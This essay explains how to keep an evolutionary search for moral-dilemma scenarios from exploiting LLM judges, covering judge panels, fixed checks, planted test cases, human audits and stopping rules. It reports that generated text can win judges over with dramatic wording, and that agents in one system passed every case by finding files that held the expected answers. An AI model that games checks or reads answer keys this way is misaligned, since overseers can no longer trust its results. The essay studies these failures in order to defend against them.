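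All of these tasks had reference answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often judges share errors about whether a dilemma is genuine, and those errors could be more or less correlated. The generator may share them too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. If a generator misses that the clinic could simply phone the patient, a judge with similar training may miss it too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges' preferences depended on model family in all four families it tested, which is a reason to keep the generator's own family off the panel.

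A panel of judges is more useful for finding ways out of a scenario than for voting on its quality, because one workable action is enough to show that the scenario fails. Suppose each of three judges misses a hidden way out 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses it 21.6% of the time, while a rule that lets any judge reject the scenario misses it only 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both rules miss it 30% of the time. Letting any judge reject a scenario will also remove some good ones. If each judge independently objects to 10% of real conflicts, at least one of the three will object to about 27% of them, so a separate check should confirm that the proposed action would work.

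Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes before relying on any panel. They used 100 labelled examples to choose a voting method for each of eight outside datasets, and plain majority voting won every time. A tester could label 100 scenarios by hand for the same purpose. *JuryProbe* (2026), which deals with factual claims, adds a step that checks a panel's riskier acceptances against evidence. For a dilemma, they would be checked against the text of the story.

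### Checks that the judge can't overrule

Some requirements don't need a judge. Wahi's system for rewriting prompts applies four fixed checks to every proposed change. Two limit the number of edits and examples, another looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and the last confirms that the prompt still produces output in the right format. The system rejects any change that fails a check, and a language-model reviewer can't override the rejection.

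A program can check these things in a dilemma:

- The text is below a word limit, so extra complications can't accumulate.
- It contains exactly two proposed actions in the expected format.
- It doesn't name either value or use phrases such as "impossible choice".
- Every fact that the tester has marked as essential is still there.
- The judge returned a readable score, with no default to fill a gap.

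Fixed checks catch only what somebody thought to list. Banning the phrase "impossible choice" won't help the search find real conflict, and a substitute such as "no answer would let her sleep" may earn the same undeserved points. The generator's instructions also need to match the limits that the checks enforce. In Wahi's system, the instructions allowed three new examples per round but the check allowed only one, so the system could reject a change that followed the instructions exactly.

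Retries need a limit too. Wahi's optimiser gets three attempts to pass the reviewer and keeps a record of the objections to each draft, so a change that passes on the third attempt may be an improvement or may only suit that reviewer. The same ambiguity arises when a dilemma generator receives a judge's comments.

Over about fifty rounds of rewriting, Wahi's automatic controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and satisfied the reviewer, but lowered performance when the system ran the new prompt. In one case the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testers can't evaluate dilemmas by counting correct answers, so they have to get that evidence from an audit.

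### Limiting the number of generations

Capping the number of generations gives the search fewer chances to find a rare mistake in the judge. If a misleading feature appears in one rewrite in a thousand and the search writes forty variants per generation, the chance that the feature appears at least once is about 11% after three generations, 33% after ten and 86% after fifty.

Capping the number of generations won't help with common faults, such as a line about agony, because they will probably appear in the first generation. It also limits how far the search can improve real conflicts. No study gives a safe number of generations for dilemmas, and the right number would depend on the judge and the generator.

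A sensible way to start is to run three to five generations, then audit the scenarios before running more. Several short searches that start from different hand-written scenarios are safer than one long search, because a flaw that takes over one family of scenarios can't spread to the others.

### Auditing with other judges and readers

The audit should begin with tests that need only model calls and end with human reading. The search must not use its results. Wahi's system hides some test cases from the models that propose changes and records only the overall pass rate on them. On the largest set of contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests a real improvement. When Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories, exact agreement reached 80% on those but 51.9% on all 54.

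The tester should first score the survivors with a judge that had no part in selection. Judges differ in strictness, so only the change in score is informative, and the new judge should also score the first generation, with old and new scenarios mixed together. Suppose the selecting judge's average rises from 0.55 to 0.85 while the new judge's rises from 0.52 to 0.56. Most of the apparent gain is then specific to the selecting judge. If both averages rise substantially, the result is encouraging but still weak evidence of improvement, because strong judges share many errors.

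Next, a reader who doesn't know the intended values should name the value behind each action. This is similar to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's filter. They cite earlier work in which a language model's value labels matched the human consensus more often than individual annotators' labels did, so a model can do most of this reading. The tester has to remove the names of the values from the text first so that the reader can't copy them. If readers see the danger to the patient but name "loyalty" or "obedience" where the tester intended confidentiality, the scenario may still be a good dilemma with the wrong label.

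The third test is to delete the sentences that announce the conflict and score the scenario again. In the overwrought clinic passage, those are the opening line about "two sacred duties" and the closing line about losing something precious. Neither line contains any facts, so the genuineness score should barely change. If scenario B drops from 0.7 back to 0.3, its wording accounted for the difference and it no longer passes. Shortening a text might lower its score regardless of which sentences are cut, so the tester should also delete equally long neutral sentences from another copy and compare the two drops.

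Next, a model should look for an action that serves both values. Choi and colleagues used separate prompts for compromises and for options that change the terms of the conflict, and limited each option to about 25 words. Separate prompts make it harder for the model to stop at the first obvious compromise. A scenario should fail only if the proposed action is possible within the story and doesn't seriously compromise either value. A person should decide borderline cases.

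### Planting scenarios with no conflict

None of these tests measures how often the selecting judge accepts a false conflict. A tester can measure this by planting scenarios already known to contain real or false conflicts. Wahi discovered the value of planted cases by accident. In a set of 47 contracts, one case had a faulty answer key that required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Any honest analysis would fail that case, but some runs passed all 47 because the agents had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each set and investigates any perfect score.

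For a dilemma judge, the equivalent is a scenario with an obvious answer and dramatic prose. If it scores well, the judge is responding to the prose. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses an even simpler test, giving a judge two identical texts to see whether it prefers one. It also checks whether the judge picks the right text when there is a real difference. In the main study, with 102 test items, a judge passed the first test but fell short on the second. A judge that rejected every dilemma would likewise pass a test of only false conflicts, so the tester should include real ones too.

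The clinic scenario can supply all four combinations. The false versions include the signed consent form, and the scores are invented.

| | Plain prose | Dramatic prose |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False conflict | 0.30 | 0.65 |

On average, a real conflict adds 0.30 to the score and dramatic prose adds 0.25, so this judge responds to drama almost as strongly as to conflict. Dramatic prose also gets the false conflict past a minimum score of 0.5, so a tester who planted only the plain version would have concluded that the judge was working.

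Everyday requests are another source of scenarios without a conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and found a tension between values in only 25% of the requests for personal advice. A tester could take some of the other 75%, confirm by hand that they contain no conflict, and have a model rewrite them in the style of the surviving scenarios.

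A handful of planted scenarios isn't enough. If the judge rejects all 20 planted false conflicts, its true acceptance rate for such scenarios could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 rejections out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. The planted scenarios should go through the judge in every generation, mixed in with the real candidates, but the search must never rewrite them. They cover only the tricks the tester knows about, so people still have to read what the search produces.

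### Reading a random sample

People should read a random sample of the surviving texts without seeing the scores or knowing which generation each text came from. In a similar check by Samvelyan, four annotators labelled 100 randomly chosen responses in one session, without knowing how the sample had been put together or what result the automated evaluators predicted. For dilemmas, readers should mark a scenario as only an apparent conflict if one option clearly prevails or a permitted action serves both values.

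If they mark 20 of 100 scenarios, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. In a collection of 2,000 survivors, that means about 270 to 580 apparent conflicts. Reading 400 scenarios and finding the same share would narrow the interval to about 16% to 24%, but would take four times the work.

That calculation assumes the scenarios are independent, but evolved texts often share an ancestor. Suppose the 100 scenarios come from five families of 20, and the correlation between faults within a family is 0.2. Under the formula used earlier for panels of judges, the sample is equivalent to 100/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 21 independent scenarios, and the interval widens to roughly 8% to 41%. Taking a few scenarios from each of many families gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of reading.

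The readers also make mistakes. If they miss 20% of the apparent conflicts and wrongly mark 10% of the real ones as apparent, a count of 20 apparent conflicts in 100 scenarios corresponds to a true share of about 14%. Two people should therefore read each scenario separately and then discuss their disagreements. It also helps to read a second sample from the highest-scoring scenarios and report it separately, since a judge's errors can be most common there.

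### When to stop the search

The search should stop when both the judge's average score and the share of apparent conflicts in the human sample have risen since the last audit. Wahi treats this pattern as a sign of overoptimisation. A rising share shows that selection is making the collection worse, whereas a high share in the first generation may only mean that the generator writes poor dilemmas.

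Small samples can make this pattern hard to see. A rise from 20 to 30 apparent conflicts per 100 could easily be chance, while a rise from 20 to 35 probably isn't. The tester doesn't need to be certain before pausing, since a pause is a minor delay and every further generation builds on the current survivors. If the score keeps rising while the human result stays flat over two or three audits, continuing wastes calls even if it does no harm.

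Planted scenarios give an earlier warning, because the tester can check them in every generation with very little effort. If false conflicts with dramatic prose start to outscore the weakest survivors, the search should pause until people have read a new sample.

After stopping the search, the tester should go back to the last generation that passed the audit and discard everything bred from it. Rewording the judge's instructions and continuing with the current survivors would keep the texts that exploited the old judge. If the tester changes the judge, the next audit needs new planted scenarios and a new human sample, because the old ones influenced the repair.
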